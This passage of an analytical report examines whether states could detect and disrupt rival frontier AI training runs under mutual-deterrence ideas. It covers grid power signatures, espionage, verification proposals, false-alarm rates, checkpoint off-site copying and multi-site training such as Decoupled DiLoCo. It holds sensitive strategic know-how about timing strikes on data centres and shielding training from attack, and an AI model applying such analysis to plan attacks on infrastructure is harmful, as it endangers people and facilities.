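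Total demand could vary far more during training than during serving, because training machines work in step. If $N$ machines each vary their demand by an amount $a$ in unison, the total varies by $Na$. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels and the total varies by only about $\sqrt{N}a$. For 10,000 machines, the total swing is 10,000 times one machine's swing in the first case and about 100 times in the second. Real training is less synchronised than this, and real serving less independent, but training clearly still produces the larger swings.

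*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes how these synchronised swings in demand pass through the site's substation to its connection with the grid. Oscillations can travel much further. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida produced a 200-megawatt oscillation that repeated every four seconds and still measured 50 megawatts in New England. A training job with a four-second step would produce swings at the same frequency, so someone with instruments on the same grid could conceivably detect a very large training job from far away.

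Power swings may not reliably identify a frontier training run. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled both training and fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model, and found that fine-tuning causes periodic swings too. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) notes that smaller jobs running at the same time add further variations. During reinforcement learning, most of the energy can go on generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as serving a model to users, so a frontier model in its last weeks of training might look from outside much like a popular chatbot.

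Operators are also trying to get rid of the swings, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that fears of blackouts and damage to the grid have become a major obstacle to new data centres, and that authorities have rejected some projects because of them. The researchers built a power supply that uses batteries and filters to smooth demand. When a rack's power use suddenly fell by 80%, the draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. If equipment like this becomes common, the best outward sign of training will fade.

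All of this research is about keeping grids stable. To measure how often an outsider could classify a site correctly, researchers would need a different kind of experiment, on many real sites whose use they knew. The problem is unsolved even with sensors inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting a given workload's physical signature, such as its power use, among the open technical challenges.

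### The start of a run

Starting a training run means loading a program onto chips that are already installed, powered and possibly in use, so it needs no new building, delivery or power line.

The Russian technology company Yandex uses some of its servers to answer requests by day and for training at night. According to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА*, Yandex executive Valery Stromov told Forbes in September 2026 that traffic at night is about a tenth of its peak. An automatic system switches the servers to training as the load falls in the evening. The change might show up in the site's night-time power use, because those servers would otherwise be idle. But it would look the same whether a training run had just begun or had been going for weeks.

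Unlike the spare servers at Yandex, a dedicated frontier training cluster is usually training something. Denain and Wu found that final runs account for only a minority of research computing. A foreign analyst who correctly detected large-scale training would still have to decide whether it was the next flagship model, a big experiment or an old run resumed. A run may also start below full size, as Olmo 3's pretraining did when it began on half the cluster.

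To learn that a particular training run has begun, a state will probably need a person inside the company or access to its computers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state cyber-espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which can spend years on an operation and recruit agents at every level of the target. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could automate AI research in secret, sets out the common objections that foreign agencies would probably find out about the project and that leaks become more likely as more people know.

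*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that cheap technical collection will come with a flood of disinformation and noise, and that electronic communications may become less secure. Counter-intelligence services might also use predictive tools to anticipate where foreign officers will meet their agents. Baker and colleagues say that states may be able to use national intelligence without anyone's agreement, but call its effectiveness unclear. That seems a fair summary of the public evidence, which gives plenty of reasons to expect spies to succeed sometimes but no success rate that a planner could put into the formula for $t_{\text{detect}}$.

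An agent who could report the first day of a training run might also know whether copies of the weights leave the site, and a planner needs both facts to time a strike. But an intelligence service with such good access might also be able to steal the weights or secretly sabotage the run, so its government may have less need for a strike than other states would.

### What the owner's consent would add

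Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements are much more hopeful, because they assume that the country under observation has entered into one. A brief for the United Nations (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and lists the properties of a frontier training run among the things a verification system might cover. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that declared work is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites.

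Their report, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways of doing this. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images appear only as a "less robust" supplement. The methods that rely on people could begin soonest. According to the report, determined cheats will probably be able to get round the technical ones until substantial further research has been done.

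*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper from Oxford, proposes monitoring every data cable into and out of a cluster to stop anyone from secretly removing the results of undisclosed work. A device on each cable would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that commits the owner to the data without revealing it. An auditor could later demand the data, check it against the hash, and have a secure facility test whether it complied with the rules. Such a system would come close to recording when the replication window closed, since the device would record a hash of any checkpoint sent over a monitored cable. However, inspectors would need permission to attach the devices.

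Even then, knowing whether a site is training or serving wouldn't tell an observer everything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verification between rivals, argues that knowing the total computation used for training, or the split between training and serving, isn't enough to rule out covert development. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is working on a fuller system that states could add to existing data centres. It is also meant for states that have reached an agreement.

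War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, the two sides' rival numbers for inspections were political judgements about how much risk of undetected cheating to accept, not seismologists' findings. The talks failed to ban all tests, and the eventual treaty left out underground ones, which would have required intrusive checks. A government considering a strike has to make a similar judgement about how much risk of bombing the wrong building it will accept.

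### Arnold's four problems

In August 2025, Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that poor observation could undermine MAIM, which depends on rivals knowing when to intervene. Arnold identified four problems, parts of which the evidence on data centres addresses better than others.

Chips, computing and data centres may be poor measures of a rival's progress, because better algorithms and training methods matter too. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it for considerably less than American frontier models cost and with much less infrastructure, so ranking AI programmes by their infrastructure would have placed DeepSeek too low. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised".

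The R1 surprise is good evidence against inferring a model's abilities from the size of a site, but weaker evidence that a leading programme could do without large sites. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and projects that the largest run in two years' time will need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips. Greater efficiency lets a developer do more with a given building, but so far the leading developers have kept wanting bigger ones. R1 should therefore worry a state deciding when to strike more than a state that only wants to know where the capacity is.

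Arnold also worries that progress will come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to be slow enough to notice. Construction gives an even longer warning, since a rival can watch a large site being built for a year or more before anyone trains a model there. Such warnings don't help much if the breakthrough comes from a new method running on chips already in place.

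Arnold is also concerned about decentralisation. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several locations, and leading Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate. Epoch's best guess is that developers will mostly keep each training run in one data centre for the next two years. These views are compatible, because a run may occupy a single building while a foreign intelligence service has dozens of buildings to choose from.

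Finally, spying can make the rivalry worse. The access that lets a state follow its rival's progress could also let it steal the technology, and the victim can't be sure which the spies are after. Each side might also spread false information to appear further behind than it is. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, although botched missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation. Satellite surveillance is probably among the more tolerable methods, but it can settle only the easier questions. Learning about a particular training run takes more provocative espionage, which is a problem for MAIM.

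MAIM's proponents don't claim that states can already see enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists transparency of AI infrastructure among the requirements for a stable regime. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for measures to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", in a passage that Arnold quotes. Their better defence is that deterrence can work on suspicion. Suspicion isn't enough for a strike, though, because the attacker has to choose which building to hit.

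### How often a flag would be wrong

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Mistakes like this can be common even with a good indicator, because the activity analysts fear is rare.

Take a hypothetical indicator that catches 90% of real frontier runs and wrongly flags 10% of other activity. No published method is known to do this well, and the numbers are only for illustration. If a share $p$ of the sites under observation are carrying out the feared run, the chance that a flag is right is

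$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}.$$

Suppose analysts are watching 200 sites, and 10 of them (5%) are carrying out such a run. The indicator flags 9 of those 10, but also 19 of the other 190, so only 9 of the 28 flagged sites (about 32%) are carrying out a run. A government that bombed every flagged site would hit about two sites without a run for every one with a run, and would still miss one run.

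Now suppose that 50 of the sites, or 25%, are carrying out the run. The same indicator flags 45 of them and 15 of the other 150, so 75% of the flags are correct. The share is higher because the analysts started from a better list, perhaps using knowledge of which companies rent which sites. Ordinary intelligence about owners and customers may therefore help as much as a better sensor.

A second indicator would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, and 5% of sites hosting a frontier training run, 81% of the sites flagged by both indicators would be hosting one, though 19% of the runs would not trigger both flags. But mistakes are often correlated. A large fine-tuning job could make a site hot and its power use rhythmic, causing false positives from both a thermal camera and an instrument on the grid.

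False alarms matter less to an attacker who wants to destroy capacity, since serving chips are part of that capacity. Hitting a serving site would still disrupt whatever depended on it, and the strike would be harder to present as a limited response to a dangerous project. For an attacker who wants to destroy a particular run, gathering better evidence also takes longer. In the earlier example, a state struck 32 days after training began. If it spent ten more days confirming its suspicion, it would strike on day 42, and a developer that had sent its first useful copy elsewhere on day 35 would lose only a week's work.

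## Engineering measurements of how soon a copy leaves the site

A first useful copy on day 35 would be very late. Developers save their work every few hours or even minutes, and a full copy could reach another city on the first day of a run at the speeds engineers have measured. Developers publish a good deal about saving but very little about where the saves go, so it is harder to establish whether they actually send a copy to another site.

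### Why developers save so often

A single AI chip usually runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or nine to eleven years, between failures, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But if chips fail independently, a cluster of 16,000 would average one chip failure every five or six hours, and memory, cables and software fail too. *TierCheck* cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips.

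Because the chips work in step, one broken chip usually sends the whole cluster back to its last checkpoint. Larger clusters are interrupted more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a Meta job using about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work less than half the time.

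Developers have to decide how often to save. Suppose each save stops training for a time $\delta$, the developer saves at intervals of $T$, and failures come at intervals of $M$ on average. The share of time lost is about

$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work that failures wipe out, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

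$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}.$$

Under the Young/Daly rule, the best interval between saves is shorter for bigger clusters because they fail more often. Quadrupling the number of chips would halve the interval if each save still took the same time.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the rule with a real training run. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, was one of five organisations that worked together on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips while it trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Its engineers detected 523 saves over 55 days. The saves came every 2.2 hours during the main stage of pretraining, every 3.3 hours once the team began training the model on longer texts, and every 1.4 hours in the last stage.

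A save in the main stage took about 18 seconds, and the run broke down every 56 hours on average. By the rule, the best interval between saves was therefore 45 minutes, but the team saved only a third as often. It lost little time as a result. By the formula, saving and failures together took up 2.2% of its time, compared with 1.3% if it had saved every 45 minutes.

Lablup also measured the losses directly. The team lost an average of 0.98 hours of training in each of 23 abnormal terminations, or 22.6 hours in all. The average is close to half the main interval, which matches the assumption in the formula. Losses varied a good deal because operators sometimes stopped a run just after a save, while some unexpected failures erased two or three hours of training.

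The largest developers have stronger reasons to save often. According to Zhao and colleagues, ByteDance and Meta have reported saving about every 30 minutes. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving at that interval would have wasted 1.7 million chip-hours, worth about $15 million, in training the largest Llama 3 model. Each of the 419 failures would have lost, on average, 15 minutes' work on 16,384 chips. Even the best interval the paper found for existing methods, a save every 32 training steps (a few minutes), would have wasted more than 300,000 chip-hours.

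### Saving often and saving elsewhere

Problems like these have led engineers to build systems that save after every training step. Zhao and colleagues' system sends each machine's part of the training state to a neighbouring machine's memory when the training network is idle. On a 128-chip cluster, it cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep a second copy of the model up to date on a few ordinary computers without copying the training state. The training machines already send one another the corrections they calculate at each step, so the network duplicates this traffic to the ordinary computers, which apply the same corrections. The system kept up with training in a test on 12 training machines and 4 copying machines. *TierCheck* can save models of up to 40 billion weights in under 10 seconds.

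The people who built these systems ran the tests themselves, on a small scale. Nobody had published a comparison of such methods on the same cluster before *FailBench* (2026), so it is hard to say which one a developer with 100,000 chips would choose.

The location of the copies matters more to an attacker than how often the developer makes them, and the fastest systems keep them very close to the training machines. A broken chip or machine is by far the most common failure, and the nearest copy is the quickest to reload. *TierCheck* deliberately puts its second copy in a machine in the same rack. A power failure in that rack would destroy both copies, so the system also sends complete checkpoints to remote storage, but less often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar preference for keeping copies in the memory of the training machines and their peers.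 ByteDance's engineers put the backup outside the group of machines that might fail together, but still inside the cluster.

A saved checkpoint may therefore still be on site, even if it is in "remote" storage. In this literature, "remote" means that the machines reach the storage over a network, and it could be in the same building or in another country. The Solar Open team saved checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each to the cluster's own storage system. The data stored there grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints, so the team seems to have kept several hundred of them. Keeping that many gives no extra protection against a strike if they are all in one place.

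Developers have good reason to keep old checkpoints, because a faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without stopping. *SCOUT* (2026) warns that such errors can contaminate several recent checkpoints before anyone notices. It proposes repeating some of the calculations and resuming only from a checkpoint that passes. Salpekar and colleagues traced one such error to 32 consecutive weights in a model with 2 trillion weights, and their investigations of numerical faults took between several hours and several days. The newest off-site copy may be unusable, so a careful developer would keep some older copies off-site too.

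Public accounts of the largest clusters only partly show how soon a copy leaves the site. Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 chips spans several nearby buildings. Salpekar and colleagues divide it into groups of thousands of chips, and each group holds a full copy of the model. Each group sits within one building, with other groups in other buildings. The groups combine their results after each step and end up with the same training state, so if one building is lost, a current copy should remain in another. This protects well against a fire, but the copies might not survive an attack on the whole site.

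No leading developer appears to have said publicly how often, if ever, it copies a full checkpoint off site. Most commercial developers probably keep copies elsewhere, because storing one costs far less than repeating months of training. But that is an inference from cost, and an attacker would want better evidence.

### Fresh weights for other machines

Reinforcement learning gives developers a reason besides backups to send weights out, because the machines that generate training data sit idle if new weights arrive late. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of chips in production spending up to 27% of their time waiting for these transfers, so engineers have worked hard to speed them up.

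The clearest public case of weights leaving the site during training is a run by the company Prime Intellect. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the run trained a model of 32 billion weights. The trainers ran on trusted central machines and sent each new version of the weights to relay servers. The relay servers kept the last five versions and passed them on to the generators, which ran on contributors' machines around the world. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, report that each 62-gigabyte transfer took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 gigabits per second, which a fast home connection can manage. If someone had destroyed the trainers, recent weights would have survived on machines in many other places.

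Transfers inside a cluster are much faster. Xiao and colleagues can update a 30-billion-weight model in about a third of a second. For models of about a terabyte, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list times in *SPARSERL-SYNC* from 740 seconds for one widely used open-source system down to about one second for their own. They took the other systems' figures from public reports, which probably describe different hardware, so the list is a poor guide to which system is best, but it does show that a frontier model's size is no longer much of an obstacle to moving it.

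Some of the newest systems are faster because they send less data. The trainers keep a precise master copy of the weights, while the generators use a rounded one. A weight in the usual 16-bit format can change only in steps of roughly 1/256 of its size, and most of the adjustments in reinforcement learning are too small to change the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same from one training step to the next, so a trainer can send only the ones that changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this shrinks an update from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes.

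Slow links between cities then become much less of a problem. In *AREAL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested updates between clusters at speeds from 0.1 to 10 gigabits per second. For a 30-billion-weight model, they sent less than 3 gigabytes per update instead of about 44.5. At the slowest speed, that cuts the transfer time from about an hour to under four minutes. A generator in another city needs one complete copy of the weights to begin with, and small updates can then keep it current.

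The generators' weights are still not a full backup. Hu and colleagues found that over 99% of the weights in the precise master copy change at each step, so an update that perfectly reproduces the rounded model doesn't reproduce the training state. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that restoring a failed trainer also requires its position in the training data. A developer left with only the generators' weights would probably have to start a new stage of reinforcement learning from them.

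Reinforcement learning also comes late in training, as it did for Olmo 3, and a model in pretraining has no generators that need copies of its weights. So for most of such a run, any off-site copy has to come from an ordinary checkpoint.

### A worked replication window

Take a hypothetical model of 2 trillion weights and a training run of 90 days. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 4 terabytes. The full training state, at 14 bytes per weight, takes up 28. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so over a link of 100 gigabits per second the two copies take

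$$\frac{4 \times 8{,}000}{100} = 320 \text{ seconds} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{28 \times 8{,}000}{100} = 2{,}240 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 5 and 37 minutes.

If the developer saves every 2.2 hours, as the Solar Open team did, and immediately sends the first save off site, the full copy arrives about 2.8 hours after training begins. The replication window is therefore 0.13% of the run. Sending every later save would keep the link busy for a little over a quarter of the time.

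A large developer may well have a faster connection. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* announces a capacity of up to 25.6 terabits per second between two neighbouring data centres. With no other traffic, that connection could carry the 28 terabytes in about nine seconds. The cluster's storage should also keep up with the link in the example, since Solar Open's storage wrote checkpoints at an average of 40 gigabytes per second, more than three times that link's speed.

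The window depends much more on what the developer chooses to do than on the equipment. These figures all refer to the same hypothetical run:

| How the developer sends full copies off site | First copy arrives after | Most work a strike can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Every save, at 100 Gbit/s | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Once a day, at 100 Gbit/s | 1 day | 1 day |
| One after another, at 1 Gbit/s | 2.7 days | 5.2 days |
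| Only when pretraining ends, on day 70 | 70 days | 70 days |
| Never | No copy | 90 days |

On the slow link, a strike late in the run can destroy more hours of training than the window lasts. Each copy takes 62 hours to send, so it is already 62 hours old when it arrives, and the developer has to rely on it for another 62 hours until the next one is complete.

The attacker in the earlier example needed 32 days to detect a run, decide and strike. Against a developer who sends out every save, it would have to act about 270 times faster. Even then it would gain very little, because a strike within the 2.8-hour window destroys at most 2.8 hours of training. A strike at a random later moment would destroy about 1.7 hours on average. Nearly all of any delay would therefore come from the time needed to restore capacity. The same applies, with an even shorter window, to a run spread over several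 distant sites that each hold a recent copy.

### Protection against theft

The most plausible reason for a developer to keep its copies at one site is fear of theft. The main public study of this problem is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and defines five levels of security.

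An off-site copy gives a thief another building to enter and more staff to recruit. A developer trying to keep out a foreign intelligence service might reasonably keep very few copies. In the extreme case, it might keep them all in the building where it trains, and a strike on day 89 would then destroy 89 days of work.

Keeping no off-site copy during a training run can be sensible in peacetime. Suppose the chance of a fire or flood destroying the site during the run is 1 in 1,000. The disaster would wipe out 45 days of training on average, so the expected loss is about an hour of training. If the developer would lose a six-month lead through theft, then an off-site copy isn't worth having if it raises the chance of theft by more than about 1 in 4,000.

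A rival's threat to bomb the site changes the calculation considerably. If the developer puts the chance of a strike during the run at 10%, the expected loss of work is four and a half days, and an off-site copy is worth having unless it raises the chance of theft by more than 1 in 40. The developer might still prefer a single site, especially if it thought the threat was a bluff, but it would have a strong reason to reconsider. If it changed its mind, it could send a full copy in 37 minutes in the worked example, provided it had already arranged a link and storage.

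This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because the early steps in its escalation ladder give the rival time to send a copy off-site as well as time to back down. An attacker that wants to destroy a run's work does better to strike without warning, but it then gives up the chance to get what it wants by threat alone.

Developers can also protect an off-site copy from theft. They can encrypt the checkpoint before it leaves and keep the key somewhere else, although the key must then survive the strike too. They could even avoid using a network, since 28 terabytes fits on a handful of drives that a guard could carry to a vault once a day. Someone might still steal both the drives and the key, but a vault that only stores encrypted data is much easier to defend than a second cluster full of machines that use the weights. A single-site policy therefore makes most sense for a developer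 who finds even this remaining risk unacceptable, perhaps a secret government project.

An attacker can't assume that any given developer is in this position. According to a RAND report on whether the American government should promote stronger security, some companies have made voluntary commitments, but their approaches are inconsistent. One company might keep its weights in a single building while another sends them to several cloud regions. A government planning a strike would have to learn the particular developer's policy, including any exceptions its engineers had made for convenience.

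Some developers may come to guard their methods as closely as their weights. RAND (2026) has extended its security framework to algorithmic insights, the discoveries about how to train models well. If a developer kept its code and experimental records only at the training site, a strike could destroy those too. The developer would then have to repeat some of its experiments as well as the training run, so the delay would be longer than the lost training time.

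## Experiments in training across several sites

An off-site copy preserves a training run's work, but the developer still needs another cluster to continue the run. If a developer trains one model at several distant sites at once and loses one of them, the others hold a recent copy of the weights and have the chips to continue, though more slowly. Google has tested this kind of training on small models, and it uses an older method to train its flagship Gemini models across several data centres.

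### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. At every step, each group runs different data through its copy and calculates a correction for every weight. The groups average their corrections and all apply the result, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the slowest one has sent its corrections.

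Training across distant sites is slow when each group of chips has to send the others a correction for every weight at every step. If each correction takes 2 bytes, a group training a model with 12 billion weights has to send about 24 gigabytes per step. Over a link of 5 gigabits per second, that takes 38 seconds, while the calculations might take only a few, so the chips would sit idle most of the time. A failure at one site would also stop the others, unless the software could drop the failed group and carry on.

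### Training apart and merging the results

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, dates from 2023 and lets each site train alone for many steps. Suppose $M$ sites start from the same weights $\theta$. Each trains on its own share of the data for $H$ steps, using an ordinary optimizer, and site $m$ ends up with weights $\theta_m$. The sites then average how far they have moved:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m).$$

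A second optimizer treats this average as one large correction and applies it to $\theta$. Every site then resumes training from the new weights. The second optimizer also carries over some of the direction of earlier corrections, which gives a much better model than averaging the sites' weights.

With $H = 24$, the sites exchange results once every 24 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of 24, but it still arrives in bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and merges them at different steps while the chips continue training. But the sites still have to keep pace with one another, and losing one could halt the run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a poster at a 2026 machine-learning conference, calls DiLoCo's merging "brittle to stragglers and transient failures".

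In April 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which describes a version that removes the wait. Each "learner" is a group of chips that trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version of the weights. At each step it collects one of 24 fragments of the weights from whichever learners are ready, merges their versions and sends back the result. It can proceed with only one learner, but waits briefly for more if there is time. Learners that have processed more data since the last merge have more influence on the result, and absent learners have none.

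A learner that returns after a long absence copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy one. Every learner therefore holds nearly everything a replacement would need, and if the learners are in different cities, each is an off-site backup for the others. Merging covers the whole model every 24 steps, so destroying one learner should lose only its chips and about 24 steps of its own work.

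### What Google DeepMind measured

The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Each training step took about as long as it did with all eight in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the laboratory's announcement, gives the speed of the links as 2 to 5 gigabits per second and highlights the result as "more than 20 times faster" than conventional methods. But the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. The more useful finding is that spreading the learners over four regions barely slowed training. In a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed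 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

The researchers tested failures separately, on smaller models. They used roughly a thousand real chips to imitate a cluster of 1.2 million. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means that one would fail somewhere in the cluster about every 26 seconds. A simulator produced a list of failures and recoveries, and the real training run followed it. Whenever a simulated chip failed, the run lost the corresponding share of its data until the chip came back.

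With eight learners, the simulated cluster spent 88% of its available time on useful training, and at least one learner was almost always running. The figure for ordinary training was 58% if it could continue without failed groups and 27% if it couldn't. The announcement compares 88% with 27%, but 58% is the fairer comparison because Google already used the better form of ordinary training for its recent models.

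The failures did little harm to the model. A 5-billion-weight model trained under them averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for one trained conventionally without failures. On image benchmarks the scores were 58.6 and 58.7. Decoupled training did slightly worse in some other tests, such as those with very little training data or with 16 learners instead of eight. The quality comparisons covered models of up to 9 billion weights, while the comparison reported for the 12-billion-weight model measured speed.

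The researchers also changed the number of learners during a run, which is closer to what a developer would do after a strike. They started with four and repeatedly raised the number to 16, to imitate spare capacity that comes and goes. The run finished in 62% of the usual time, while ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%. Another test combined two generations of Google's chips, whose speeds differed by up to 18%. It matched the quality of a run in which every learner waited for the slowest. A developer who had lost a site could therefore bring in older or borrowed chips from several places, without finding one cluster big enough for the whole run. This would shorten $R$, the time needed to restore capacity.

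### Reinforcement learning over four regions

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because the generators receive only new weights and send back only their attempts. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept the trainer at one site in the United States and put the generators in other countries. Like Peng and colleagues' system, theirs sends only the weights that have changed. For a model with 8 billion weights, this reduces each update from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes. The update takes about three seconds to reach Canada, and the generators keep working while it is sent.

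With models of 4 to 14 billion weights and generators in Canada, throughput was 1.3% to 8.9% lower than in a single data centre. The team estimated the single-site throughput rather than measuring it, by taking the timings from its real runs and replacing the transfer times with those of a fast internal network. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of distance.

The team then placed one of the same four generators in each of Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Throughput was 13.7% lower than with all four in Canada. A comparison system that sent the full weights each time lost 83% of its throughput.

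AuroraRL gives each generator its tasks on a short lease. If a generator disappears, the lease expires and another takes over the task. In a test with four generators, one dropped out at step 6. Throughput fell from about 13,400 tokens (fragments of text) per second to 4,700, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 with the remaining three. It returned to 13,500 after a replacement joined at step 14. The design should also handle the loss of a whole region, but this test removed only one generator, which ran on a single chip.

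The trainer is still a single point of failure. If it fails, the operators have to restart it from a checkpoint, and the checkpoints are stored in the trainer's hub. A strike on that site could destroy both the trainer and the checkpoints, leaving only the generators' weights to resume from.

### What developers do in production

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has used a similar arrangement for a much larger model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.04 trillion weights, using AI chips in three regions. After every step, the training cluster uploaded a few gigabytes of weight changes to cloud storage. Generator clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

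Cursor reports that the generators and the simulated coding environments had many partial or full outages without stopping the training job. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the model was large and the failures were real. But the company still updated the weights on one training cluster, so this doesn't show that a run can survive the loss of that cluster.

Google has gone further by pretraining models across data centres. According to *Gemini* (2023), it trained the largest model of that generation on blocks of its own AI chips in several data centres. Google's network was fast enough to keep all the blocks working in step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same approach with several blocks of 8,960 chips each. When some chips failed, the software dropped the affected group within tens of seconds and continued training at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered.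 Previously, training could be held up for ten minutes or more waiting for healthy machines.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the lost time went on rearranging the work after failures, and the rest on rare cases in which the automatic method didn't work. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a similar measure of 97% for the first Gemini, which trained on a smaller scale. These are Google's own measurements, but they come from real runs and show that ordinary training can span several data centres with little waste.

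These examples don't show that training can span a continent. For the hypothetical model of 2 trillion weights, the corrections from one training step fill 4 terabytes. If each step takes 10 seconds, sending them within the step requires a link of about 3.2 terabits per second. That is hundreds of times faster than the links in Google DeepMind's experiment, but an eighth of the capacity that Yandex Cloud announced between two neighbouring data centres. A company with enough fibre can train in the ordinary way across several buildings, and fibre is easier to provide over short distances. "Multiple datacenters" may therefore mean buildings close enough for one attack to reach them all.

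Decoupled DiLoCo sends only one fragment in 24 at each step, which would reduce the required bandwidth to about 133 gigabits per second. The researchers also compressed the merged differences from 16 bits per weight to 4, which raised the error of a 2-billion-weight model by only 0.09%, whereas compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. With 4-bit compression, the link in the example would need about 33 gigabits per second, which is realistic between distant cities. This calculation assumes that the method still works on a model more than 100 times larger than any in the paper.

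### What losing a site would cost

The simulated failures affected scattered chips, which came back after a while. A strike would remove a whole site for months or for good. Suppose a run uses $M$ equal sites, an attacker destroys $k$ of them on day $t$, and the survivors continue immediately. The run keeps a fraction $(M-k)/M$ of its speed, so the earlier formula for the delay becomes

$$D = (T-t)\,\frac{k}{M-k}.$$

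Losing one of four sites on day 30 of a 90-day run delays completion by 20 days. Losing two delays it by 60 days, and losing three by 180. The single-cluster developer in the earlier example would be delayed by more than 400 days. An attacker has to destroy most of the sites to cause a long delay to a multi-site run.

Spreading a training run across sites doesn't add capacity, so the rough estimate of the work a programme loses is still $xB$. But low-communication training makes it less likely that the surviving chips will be too scattered to use. Three medium-sized sites, each too small to train a frontier model alone, might be able to train one together.

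The surviving sites might have to pause training. In Google DeepMind's design, a learner can fail while its part of the syncer keeps running. If they were in the same building, a strike would destroy both, which is worse than losing the learner alone. The researchers keep checkpoints for failures the system can't handle, and the developer would probably have to restart from one. This would probably take hours or days if a copy was stored at another site. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a different method, in which sites mix their weights approximately instead of agreeing exactly at every merge, so training suffers less when some of them fail to communicate. The method was tested on models with up to about a billion weights.

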